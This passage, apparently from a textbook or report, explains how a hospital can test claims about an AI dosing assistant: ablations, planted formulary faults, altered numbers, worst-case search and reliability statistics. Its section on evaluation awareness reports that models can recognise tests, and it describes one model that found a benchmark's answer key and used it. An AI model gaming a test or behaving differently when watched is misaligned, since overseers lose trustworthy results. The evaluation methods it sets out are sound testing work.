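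The 2026 paper also assumes that a correct model is among the candidates, but it uses this assumption to argue that the Predictor will be accurate, not to prove the safety bound. The theorem defines a dangerous Predictor by the harm that the ideal posterior expects, so the bound holds whether or not the posterior is right about the world.

However, a hospital wants to know whether patients will come to harm, not whether an ideal reasoner would have expected it. To infer the first from the second, it must also assume that the posterior recognises the relevant hazards. Bengio and colleagues say that whether it does is a separate question, which their theorems do not settle. The difficulty that the note identified now lies in the theorem's definition of danger instead of its premises.

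How serious this is depends on the use. For a general system, checking that the posterior accounts for every important hazard looks as hard as checking safety directly. For a narrow one, the premise requires less than an exactly true theory, and people can test part of it. A pharmacist could describe known hazards to the Predictor and check whether it gives each a high probability of harm, but this would not test how it handles hazards that nobody knows about yet.

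## How to test a claimed structural property

Nobody has yet run the experiments that could refute the premises behind Scientist AI. The dosing assistant is a finished product, so a hospital can test its maker's claim before relying on it. An evaluator, perhaps an engineer working with a pharmacist, could use a six-step procedure.

1. Restate the claim so that some observation could refute it.
2. Discard versions of the claim that a useless system would also satisfy.
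3. Check conformance by confirming that the deployed assistant contains the mechanism and that nothing gets around it.
4. Switch the mechanism off and compare failure rates.
5. Plant faults in the documents and record what the assistant does.
6. Search for the worst cases as well as the typical ones.

### Restating the claim

The maker says the assistant is safe because every sentence links to a document. No observation could refute this, because the maker hasn't said which harm the links prevent. Once the evaluator fills in the five parts of a structural claim, they find at least four different claims in the maker's statement.

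- The link claim: no sentence appears on the nurse's screen without a link to an existing formulary page.
- The match claim: every dose on the screen appears on the linked page, for the same drug and the same kind of patient.
- The source claim: the assistant takes every dose from the formulary and never from its training.
- The benefit claim: the assistant displays fewer wrong doses than it would without the links.

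A single unlinked sentence would refute the link claim, and a dose missing from its linked page would refute the match claim. The source claim fails if the assistant keeps giving the old dose after someone changes it in the formulary. The benefit claim fails if the assistant makes as many errors without the links.

An evaluator can find out which claims are trivial by imagining the worst system that would still satisfy them. A program that linked every sentence to a random formulary page would satisfy the link claim, so satisfying it isn't evidence that the doses are right. Seo and colleagues found that many links in commercial systems led to real pages that didn't support the sentence.

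An assistant that refused every question would satisfy the match claim, so the evaluator should also require a minimum answer rate, for example 90% of the test questions that the formulary covers. The evaluator should also test the software that produces the maker's scores. If it finds that, say, 97% of links support their sentences, the evaluator can shuffle the links among the sentences and run it again. If it still approves, say, 60% of them, it is probably responding to the similarity of formulary pages more than to the doses on them.

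### Checking the deployed version

A design document is weak evidence of what is running. OpenAI and Anthropic found that test environments they had believed to be isolated were not. The evaluator can read the link-checker's code and compare its hash with that of the program on the hospital's computers. A more direct test is to insert a sentence with a dead link into the assistant's output just before the link-checker runs, and see whether the sentence reaches the nurse.

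The evaluator then lists every place where an answer can appear and repeats the test in each one. The list should include the nightly handover sheet, nurses' phones and any ward that still has an old test version. If the dead link shows up in one of these places, the link claim is false for the hospital as a whole, though it may hold for the other wards.

An update may invalidate some results and leave others intact. The link-checker works the same way whichever model writes the sentences, so replacing the model doesn't affect the link claim if the checker and the routes to the screen stay the same. Results about how the model uses documents are much easier to invalidate. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models kept to a remembered fact when the documents in front of them gave a different one. Adding four worked examples to the model's instructions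 raised the rate from 5.4% to 12.6%, but supplying ten passages instead of one made no clear difference.

An evaluator would have struggled to predict which of those two changes mattered. The evaluator should therefore record the versions of the model, its instructions, the search software and the formulary, and repeat the tests of the model's behaviour when any of them changes.

### Switching the mechanism off

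In an ablation test, the evaluator puts the same questions to the assistant with the mechanism on and with it off. Suppose the assistant gives 12 wrong doses in 2,000 questions with the link-checker on, and also 12 with it off. The link-checker removes bad links, but it doesn't prevent wrong doses. If the evaluator then switches off the search, so that the model answers without any formulary pages, and wrong doses rise to 200, the pages were preventing most of the errors. The number of questions needed depends on how rare the failures are.

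Zhao and colleagues ran ablations on their agent for analysing companies' environmental and social records. With all its parts, the agent answered 207 of 246 questions correctly (84.15%). It answered 194 correctly without the component that searches company reports, and 192 without the one that researches the web. Each part helped a little, but the agent without its document search could still use the web and what the model had learned in training. If two safeguards catch the same errors, removing either one alone may change nothing, so the evaluator should also test the system with both removed.

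An unchanged failure rate can also mean that the questions were too easy, so the test needs questions that the model gets wrong without the mechanism. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used questions about whether a treatment works, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. On 27 general health questions, GPT-5 was right 81.6% of the time without any document and 98.7% of the time with one document that human assessors had rated as correct and credible. The effect is large, but the researchers chose the documents, and an assistant that does its own searching will sometimes find worse ones.

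### Planting faults

Next, the evaluator makes a test copy of the formulary and puts errors in it. The doses in these examples are illustrative.

| Fault | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| False page | The page gives 400 mg instead of 40 mg | Question the dose or decline to give it |
| Outdated page | An old edition gives a dose that the hospital has since lowered | Use the current edition or state the date |
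| Conflicting pages | One page gives 40 mg and another 60 mg | Report both and point out the conflict |
| Missing page | The formulary has no page for the drug | Tell the nurse that the formulary doesn't cover it |

For each answer, the evaluator records whether the assistant repeated the error with a valid link, flagged it, declined to answer or gave the right dose anyway. The first result is the most dangerous, because a nurse who opens the link will find the same wrong dose.

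The evaluator has to decide before the test which response counts as a failure. If the assistant repeats 400 mg from the false page, it fails a claim that it catches errors in the formulary, but its behavior fits the source claim. If it reports what the page contains and flags the error, its behavior fits both claims.

Planted pages must also be believable. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) requires that the false answer differ from the true one, that it sound credible to a naive reader and that the document not label it as false. Without such checks, a test may measure only whether the assistant can spot an absurd claim.

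Amirshahi and colleagues planted both correct and false documents. They measured how often GPT-5 correctly answered neutrally worded questions when it received a single document.

| Document supplied | 27 general health questions | 22 Covid-19 questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Correct and credible page | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Misleading page written by people | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Text that a language model wrote to promote the wrong answer | 2.6% | 31.1% |

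When shown a false document, GPT-5 and the five other models in the experiment gave up many answers that they would have got right without it. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the models resisted falsehoods about Covid-19 better because developers had trained them with that topic in mind. They also report that models can remain accurate when they see a correct document alongside the false one, which is closer to how a working system would retrieve a planted page.

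A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each answer was right. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of a second language model and found close agreement. Such agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, because Ding and colleagues found two models that agreed closely with each other about whether sources supported statements but only moderately with people. However, judging whether an answer endorses a treatment is easier, and the differences in the table are too large to be due to a few wrong verdicts.

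The evidence on conflicting documents is much weaker. *Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions about 1,476 medicines, using research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. The models received either the most relevant abstracts or the ones that contradicted each other most. The researchers scored the answers by counting the words they shared with official Australian leaflets. They report that contradictory abstracts lowered this score by 18.2% on average, but the scores in their table imply a drop of about 12%.

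The paper's table also shows a drop of about 9% when the models received the abstracts that contradicted each other least. Replacing the most relevant abstracts may therefore have caused most of the damage, whether or not the replacements conflicted. Counting shared words is also a poor way to score a dose, since "take 40 mg daily" and "take 400 mg daily" differ by only one word. An evaluator testing the dosing assistant should score the number, the unit and the patient group separately.

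When a document is missing, the assistant may mistake the lack of information for evidence. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) calls this an "abstention failure". In its example, a user asked how much a company had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The documents didn't contain the answer, but the system replied that the company had raised nothing. The dosing assistant would make the same mistake if it found no formulary entry for a pair of drugs and told the nurse that they don't interact.

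An evaluator who wants a language model to read thousands of answers should test that model with planted faults too. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a model that had to find out-of-place phrases in large batches of documents. It found 4 of the 144 and confidently reported others that weren't there, including a "telepathic squirrel". Some of the test documents should therefore contain no fault, so that the evaluator can count false alarms.

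### Changing a number in the source

An evaluator can test whether an assistant takes its answers from the pages it links to by making a small change to a correct page. The evaluator asks about a drug's dose, changes it in the formulary from, say, 40 mg to 45 mg, and asks again. If the assistant still answers 40 mg and links to the page, the dose probably came from its training.

Abbas and colleagues did this with factual questions and five retrieved passages. They took a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. In the table, the first column of results excludes answers that gave neither number, and the second is a share of all answers.

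| Model | Kept the old number | Gave the new number but objected to it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 8.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 13.3% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.7% | 0.9% |

The four largest models included a citation in 89% to 100% of the answers that kept the old number, about as often as in answers that used the passages. A reader therefore could not tell from the presence of a citation whether an answer used the passages. The largest Qwen model often gave a more useful answer, with the number in the passage, the old number from memory and a warning that the source seemed wrong.

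Abbas and colleagues also tested software that judges whether a passage supports an answer, and it could not tell the two groups of answers apart. They argue that such software is bound to fail because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with it. That is true in ordinary use, when the page and the model's memory usually match, but it doesn't explain this result, because every passage in the experiment contradicted the old number. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model kept the old number in 35 answers, and none of them cited a passage containing that number. A simple program that looked for the number in the cited text would have flagged all 35, and a hospital could check doses in the same way.

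The size of the change affects the result. When the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, the 7-billion-parameter model kept the original date in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved dates by 120 to 200 years. An evaluator changing a dose of 40 mg should therefore try both 45 mg and 400 mg. A model may be right to reject 400 mg, but if it displays 40 mg without comment and links to a page that gives 400 mg, the link is misleading and nobody learns that the page is wrong.

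The same model was also more likely to keep the old number when the fact was familiar. It did so in 13.2% of cases where it could have given that number without any passages, and in 2.9% of cases where it couldn't. For the dosing assistant, the riskiest pages are probably those where the hospital has chosen an unusual dose for a common drug.

This kind of experiment is easy to spoil by leaving the original fact somewhere in the text. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in a heading. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. In a formulary, the evaluator would have to change the dose in every table, heading and summary where it appears.

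The evaluator also needs a run in which nothing changes, because the rate after a change can be meaningless without a baseline. In one version of their experiment, Khan and Bhuyan copied words from an answer into a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage in 100% of the unedited runs and 79% to 90% of the edited runs, so the high rate after the edit is not evidence that the copied words attract citations. In their main version, they put the words into a passage that the answer had not cited, so the rate in unedited runs was zero. The citation then moved to the edited passage in 2.9% to 14.8% of cases, depending on the set of questions.

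Keeping the old number does not conclusively prove that a model ignored the page, since it may have read the page and rejected its number. Either way, the source claim is false for that answer. The models in these experiments are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the rise with size within the Qwen family may not continue at larger sizes.

### Searching for the worst case

A claim that an assistant cannot fail has to hold even in the worst case. Typical questions only show how the assistant usually performs, so the evaluator should search for inputs that might make it fail.

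In the experiment by Amirshahi and colleagues, GPT-5's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of false document it was given. On the general health questions, GPT-5 was right 55.9% of the time when a language model had rewritten an existing misleading page, but only 2.6% of the time when the language model had written a new page to argue for the wrong answer. A tester who tried only rewritten pages would have thought GPT-5 much more robust than it was. The wording of questions also matters. Without any documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 66.7% when the question assumed the wrong answer. A nurse who asks the assistant to confirm a dose may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks what the dose is.

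Each design fails where its assumptions fail, so testers have to adapt to the design. They read how the mechanism works, list its assumptions and build cases that violate each one. The link-checker only checks whether a page exists, so a tester wouldn't spend long on dead links. Wrong doses with real links are better targets. Examples include doses for drugs with similar names, doses from pages that list adult and child amounts side by side, and doses in micrograms. When a case produces an error, the tester tries variations of it.

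A fixed list of test cases loses value once the maker has seen it, because the maker can fix just those cases. After each repair, the evaluator needs new cases aimed at the new design. If the testers find no failures, the report should say how long they worked, what they knew about the design and what access they had, because a few hours of guessing by someone who has never seen the code is very weak evidence that no failure exists.

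### What access each check needs

| Check | Access |
|---|---|
| Restating the claim and discarding trivial versions | The maker's description of the design |
| Conformance | The code and settings of the deployed version, its logs, and a way to insert test sentences |
| Switching the mechanism off | A copy of the assistant with parts that the evaluator can disable |
| Planting faults and changing numbers | The assistant's outputs, and a test copy that uses an edited formulary |
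| Searching for the worst case | All of the above, with permission to ask many questions |

The hospital is well placed to run these tests because it owns the formulary. It can edit a copy and observe the answers without seeing the model's parameters, even if the maker rents the model from another company.

More access to the model would permit other tests, but these aren't always better. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods that try to detect answers from memory without editing the source. The most successful needed the probability that the model gave to each piece of text, with and without the retrieved passages, and the leading commercial models don't reveal these probabilities. Even these methods were not accurate enough to act on, partly because they detected what a model knew rather than what it had used. An evaluator who can edit the source therefore loses little by not having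 the probabilities.

Some questions require access to a model's parameters. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), for example, investigates how a model generates citations internally. Other questions require training records. Without them, an evaluator can't tell whether the test questions were in the training data, or whether the developers of a system like Scientist AI kept the consequences of its answers out of training.

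An evaluator who sees only outputs can still refute a claim. For example, one wrong dose with a valid link disproves the match claim. But the evaluator needs the code to support a claim that something cannot happen. If the maker refuses to provide the code, the evaluator can report how often failures occurred, but not that the design prevents them.

### Models that recognise a test

All the tests of the model's behaviour assume that it acts the same way on the ward as it does in the tests. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". A model with this ability might be more careful in tests than in use, or less careful because it treats the test as unreal.

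*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. Each model read records of 413 test sessions and 333 sessions with real users, and answered questions about which kind each one was. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested did best. Some of this performance may come from incidental clues. The identity of the model that had taken part in a real session explained about 11% of the variation in the scores, though it should have had no effect on them.

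A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and in either case it may not act on that knowledge. Li and colleagues measured only the ability to recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9% of the records from one alignment evaluation. The paper also describes a model that guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it.

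The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes three relevant studies. Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this, which shows that it can happen but not how often it happens by accident. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

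Evaluation awareness doesn't affect how the evaluator restates the claim or discards trivial versions. It also doesn't affect conformance checks on ordinary code, because the link-checker treats a dead link the same way whether or not the model detects a test. It does weaken the results of ablations, planted faults and searches for the worst case, which all depend on what the model writes. Planted faults are especially vulnerable because a strange number in a page can itself suggest a test. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model may have objected frequently because it detected a test, or it may simply have noticed a factual error.

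If the assistant can recognise a test, good results become less reliable, while bad results mostly remain informative. A wrong dose displayed during a test refutes the claim that the assistant cannot display one, even if it would have been more careful with a real nurse. If no wrong dose appears, the assistant may have been more careful because it recognised the test. The hospital can reduce this doubt by using questions that nurses actually asked, in the same format and with the same surrounding data, and by checking a sample of real answers after deployment. It could also use Li and colleagues' published software to see how easily the model tells the hospital's test questions from real ones.

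### Possible verdicts

A claim is refuted if the evaluator observes something the claim rules out. It is supported within a stated scope if it survives a serious attempt to refute it and the report names the versions, places and conditions the attempt covered. It is untestable as stated if no observation would count against it, or if the maker withholds the access needed to test it. A maker can restate a refuted claim as a rate, but the new claim needs its own test. The results in this table are illustrative.

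| Claim about the dosing assistant | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence appears without a link to an existing formulary page | Engineers read the link-checker's code and found no way around it on any ward's screen | Supported for those screens and that version of the software |
| Every dose on the screen appears on the linked page | 9 of 2,000 doses did not | Refuted |
| The assistant takes every dose from the formulary | It kept the old dose for 14 of 300 altered pages | Refuted |
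| The link-checker reduces the number of wrong doses | 12 wrong doses in 2,000 questions with it on, and 12 with it off | No benefit found; refuted if the test was large enough to detect the claimed reduction |
| The model never learned from the test questions | The supplier won't release its training records | Untestable without those records |
| The assistant is safe because every sentence links to a document | The maker doesn't say what event would prove this wrong | Untestable as stated |

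## How much evidence a claim of reliability needs

Once a test has refuted the claim that the dosing assistant never displays a wrong dose, its maker can instead claim a low error rate, such as "fewer than one answer in 10,000 contains a wrong dose". A hundred right answers are little evidence for such a claim. How many answers the hospital has to check depends on how low the claimed rate is and on what engineers already know about the design. All figures about the assistant are illustrative.

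### What a clean run shows

Suppose that every answer has the same probability *p* of containing a wrong dose, and that errors are independent. The probability that *n* answers in a row are all correct is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For large *n* it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean answers, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 clean answers. If one answer gives a wrong dose, the maker needs about 47,000 answers in total, with no second wrong dose.

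The 95% is a property of the test. If the true failure rate is above 1 in 10,000, a run of 30,000 answers has less than a 5% chance of containing no failures. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, for an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so a hospital that has seen 75 days without a wrong dose, and knows nothing else about the assistant, has an even chance of another 75 such days.

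### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

For life-critical systems such as flight controls, engineers have aimed for failure probabilities as low as one in a billion per ten-hour flight. That target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that, at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

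Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see such a system fail once. The average wait is more than a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000 running at the same time.

Repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still leave developers with an impractically long wait. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to below 0.001 as its developers removed bugs. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The wait grows because testing tends to reveal frequent faults early, so the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on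 some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

The dosing assistant's target of 1 in 10,000 is far more modest, and a computer could put 30,000 questions to it overnight. But checking the answers would take a pharmacist 1,000 hours, at two minutes each. Butler and Finelli note that with conventional programs, too, deciding whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

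According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks.

### Structure as prior evidence

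Knowledge of a system's design can reduce the testing it needs. For example, an engineer reads the code of the link-checker, the short program that withholds sentences without a working link. She judges that there is a 50% chance that no bad link can ever get through. If one can, she expects it to happen once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers then make 3,000 attempts, and the program blocks them all.

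A program that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass this test with probability 0.999^3,000, or about 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the probability that failure is impossible is now

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

The probability that the next bad link gets through is the remaining 0.05 multiplied by 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 21,000. An observer who initially thought every failure rate equally likely would estimate about 1 in 3,000 after the same test, and would need about 21,000 clean attempts to reach the engineer's figure. If the engineer's judgement was sound, reading the code saved about 18,000 tests.

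The answer depends heavily on that judgement, as the same calculation with other starting points shows.

| Probability that failure is impossible, before testing | After 3,000 clean attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99% |

It also depends on the failure rate she assumes if failure is possible. If a faulty link-checker would let through only 1 bad link in 10,000, it would probably pass the test too, and her confidence that the checker never fails would rise only from 50% to 57%. Littlewood and Strigini show that anyone who wants to conclude from a thousand hours of testing that a system will typically run for a million hours without failure must essentially believe it before the test starts.

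A belief that a new product is reliable needs evidence of its own. A developer's track record provides some, but less than developers tend to claim. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all *n* of its past uses, and nobody had an opinion beforehand about how well it works, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. They consider this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how alike two programs are.

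Engineers can get stronger evidence about the link-checker by studying its code or proving that it meets its specification. They can't do the same for the claim that the language model never misreads a dose, because nothing in the model's design makes a misreading impossible. The claim's starting probability is therefore close to zero, and the hospital's only evidence for it is the 30,000 answers.

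### A complex component with a simple backup

A sound structural argument about one component can also support a claim about a whole system. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement was that the system fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and its engineers might reasonably have claimed that it had no design faults.

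Two components that each fail once in 1,000 demands will usually fail together more often than once in a million, the product of their failure rates, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of questions are hard, and each of two dose-checkers fails on 10% of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each fails once in 1,000 questions overall. Even if their failures on hard questions are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all questions, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the product of their overall failure rates.

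Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a product that is safe to use. Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex component, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let *p*_B be the probability that the simple component, B, is imperfect, meaning that at least one demand exists on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

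Both components can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. The proof cautiously assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B is imperfect is fixed by its design and doesn't vary between demands. For someone who already knows *p*_A, learning whether B is imperfect would not change the probability that A fails on a given demand, so that probability can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect.

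In the hospital, A could be the language model and B the program that enforces the formulary's maximum dose. If the model proposes a dose above the maximum in 1 answer in 1,000, and the program has a 1% probability of containing a fault, the probability that such a dose reaches the screen is at most 1 in 100,000. Establishing that figure by testing would take about 300,000 answers with no such dose reaching the screen.

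The result holds only under certain conditions.

- Either component can prevent the failure by itself, and they share almost no machinery.
- "Perfect" means that B never fails in the way that matters. A proof that B meets its specification is evidence of this, but the specification may be wrong.
- The estimate of *p*_A comes from demands like those in real use.
- Doubts about A and doubts about B are independent.
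- The failure in question is a failure to act. B may also act when it shouldn't, for example by withholding a correct dose in an emergency, and the hospital has to count such cases separately.

Independent doubts are the hardest condition to meet. If A fails during testing, assessors may suspect that its developers misunderstood the requirements, and the same misunderstanding could have affected B. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term *C* for the probability of a failure from a cause common to both components:

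P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B.

They suggest that well-designed systems could support values of 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *p*_A and 1 in 100 for *p*_B, which give a total of about 2 in 100,000. Half of this comes from *C*, and improving either component would not reduce that half. In the hospital, both the model and the program rely on the formulary. If 1 question in 5,000 concerns a drug whose listed maximum is too high, the limit on the probability of an excessive dose rises from 1 in 100,000 to 21 in 100,000.

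A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extends the approach to a backup that is only "quasi-perfect". Another extension, which Littlewood and Rushby credit to Littlewood and Povyakalo, does not assume that the doubts are independent. Someone who is 95% confident that *p*_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that *p*_B is too, can multiply the two bounds and add the two doubts, which gives 85% confidence that the joint probability is below 1 in 100 million.

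### Errors that accumulate over a task

An AI agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and one bad step can spoil the result. Suppose the hospital extends the assistant so that it reviews a patient's whole medication chart in 50 steps, and that each step goes right 99% of the time. The probability that all 50 go right is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61.

Nearly four in ten reviews would contain an error. For 99% of reviews to be error-free, each step would have to go right about 99.98% of the time, which allows one error in 5,000 steps.

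This calculation assumes that the agent never corrects itself. If it noticed and repaired half of its errors, about 78% of reviews would end with no errors left. The product is exact if 99% is the probability that a step goes right when all the earlier ones did. If testers instead average over all steps, including those that went wrong only because of an earlier mistake, they will underestimate how many reviews are free of errors.

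### Average success and repeated success

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it will succeed twice at the same task. For example, if two agents each succeed in 60% of runs, one might always succeed on the same 60% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while the other might have a 60% chance of succeeding each time it attempts any task.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
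| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| Tasks on which at least one of five runs succeeds | 60% | 99% |
| Tasks on which all five runs succeed | 60% | 8% |

Researchers call the second row pass@5 and the third pass^5. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can run five attempts and keep one that works. Pass^5 is more useful to a hospital where a nurse asks once and acts on the answer, because it measures how often the assistant gets a question right on all five attempts. The steady agent is also easier to manage, since the hospital can find the questions it always gets wrong and send them to a pharmacist.

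### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured such differences in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures in total, borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
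- Robustness is how much of its accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or users word their requests differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is more confident when it is right.
- Safety is how often it breaks set rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and how serious the consequences are.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA that require web browsing and multi-step reasoning, along with tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the data format, made tools fail at random, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

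Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The improvement was moderate on τ-bench, a structured benchmark, and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some lost accuracy when the researchers merely reworded a request.

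Newer models estimated their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but a nurse can't use that figure to decide which answers to check. The newest models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, which is a concern for a system that calculates doses.

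Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Their tests are also too small to measure rare failures. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Even if an agent passed all 26, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for new tasks of that kind would be about 11%, and repeating the same tasks five times would not lower that bound much.

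Low values of their consistency score also make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. For a task with success rate *p̂* over the five runs, the score is (2*p̂* − 1)², which is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail. An agent equally likely to succeed or fail on each run should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and some splits are very uneven.

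One objection to this work is that sufficiently capable models will be reliable, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. The objection is stronger when accuracy is higher. With an average success rate of 60%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 8% to 60%, as with the two agents above. With an average of 99.9%, pass^5 must be at least 99.5%, so measuring reliability separately would add little.

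The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (September 2026) adds recoverability and governability as dimensions for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. It also warns that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their mix of difficulty and the judge that scores the results.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A language model often does the scoring, because people are too slow to check thousands of answers. Its mistakes distort the measured failure rate, but testers can correct for them if they know two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. Suppose the judge flags 10% of the assistant's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If the true failure rate is *r*, the judge flags 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones:

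0.10 = 0.90*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*), so *r* = (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.059.

The true error rate is 5.9%, so about 59 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The judge flags 53 of them, but it also flags 47 of the 941 correct answers, so nearly half of the answers it flags are correct.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity were 0.92 instead of 0.95, the same measured rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 2.4%, and if it were 0.97, a true rate of 8%. Testers have to measure both numbers by having people check a sample of the judge's verdicts on this kind of answer. A single figure for agreement, such as the 90.5% that Seo and colleagues reported for their judge, doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms.

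The correction is of little use for rare failures. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 would raise about 1,500 false alarms in 30,000 correct answers, and a pharmacist would have to check them all to find out whether the run was clean. Missed errors also weaken the bound. If the judge misses a random 10% of wrong doses, the maker needs about 33,000 clean answers instead of 30,000. If the judge always overlooks confusion between milligrams and micrograms, no number of clean answers will reveal that fault.

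### When the calculation stops applying

The bound of 3/*n* holds only if the test questions are drawn in the same proportions as those the assistant will get in use. Suppose it never errs on adult doses but gets 1 in 100 children's doses wrong. If only 30 of 30,000 test questions are about children, there is a 74% chance that the test will show no errors, which would put the maximum error rate at 1 in 10,000. On a ward where a fifth of the questions concern children, the assistant would give a wrong dose in 1 answer in 500, 20 times that maximum. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. For the same reason, the hospital can't count deliberately difficult questions towards *n*, and error-free results are weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test.

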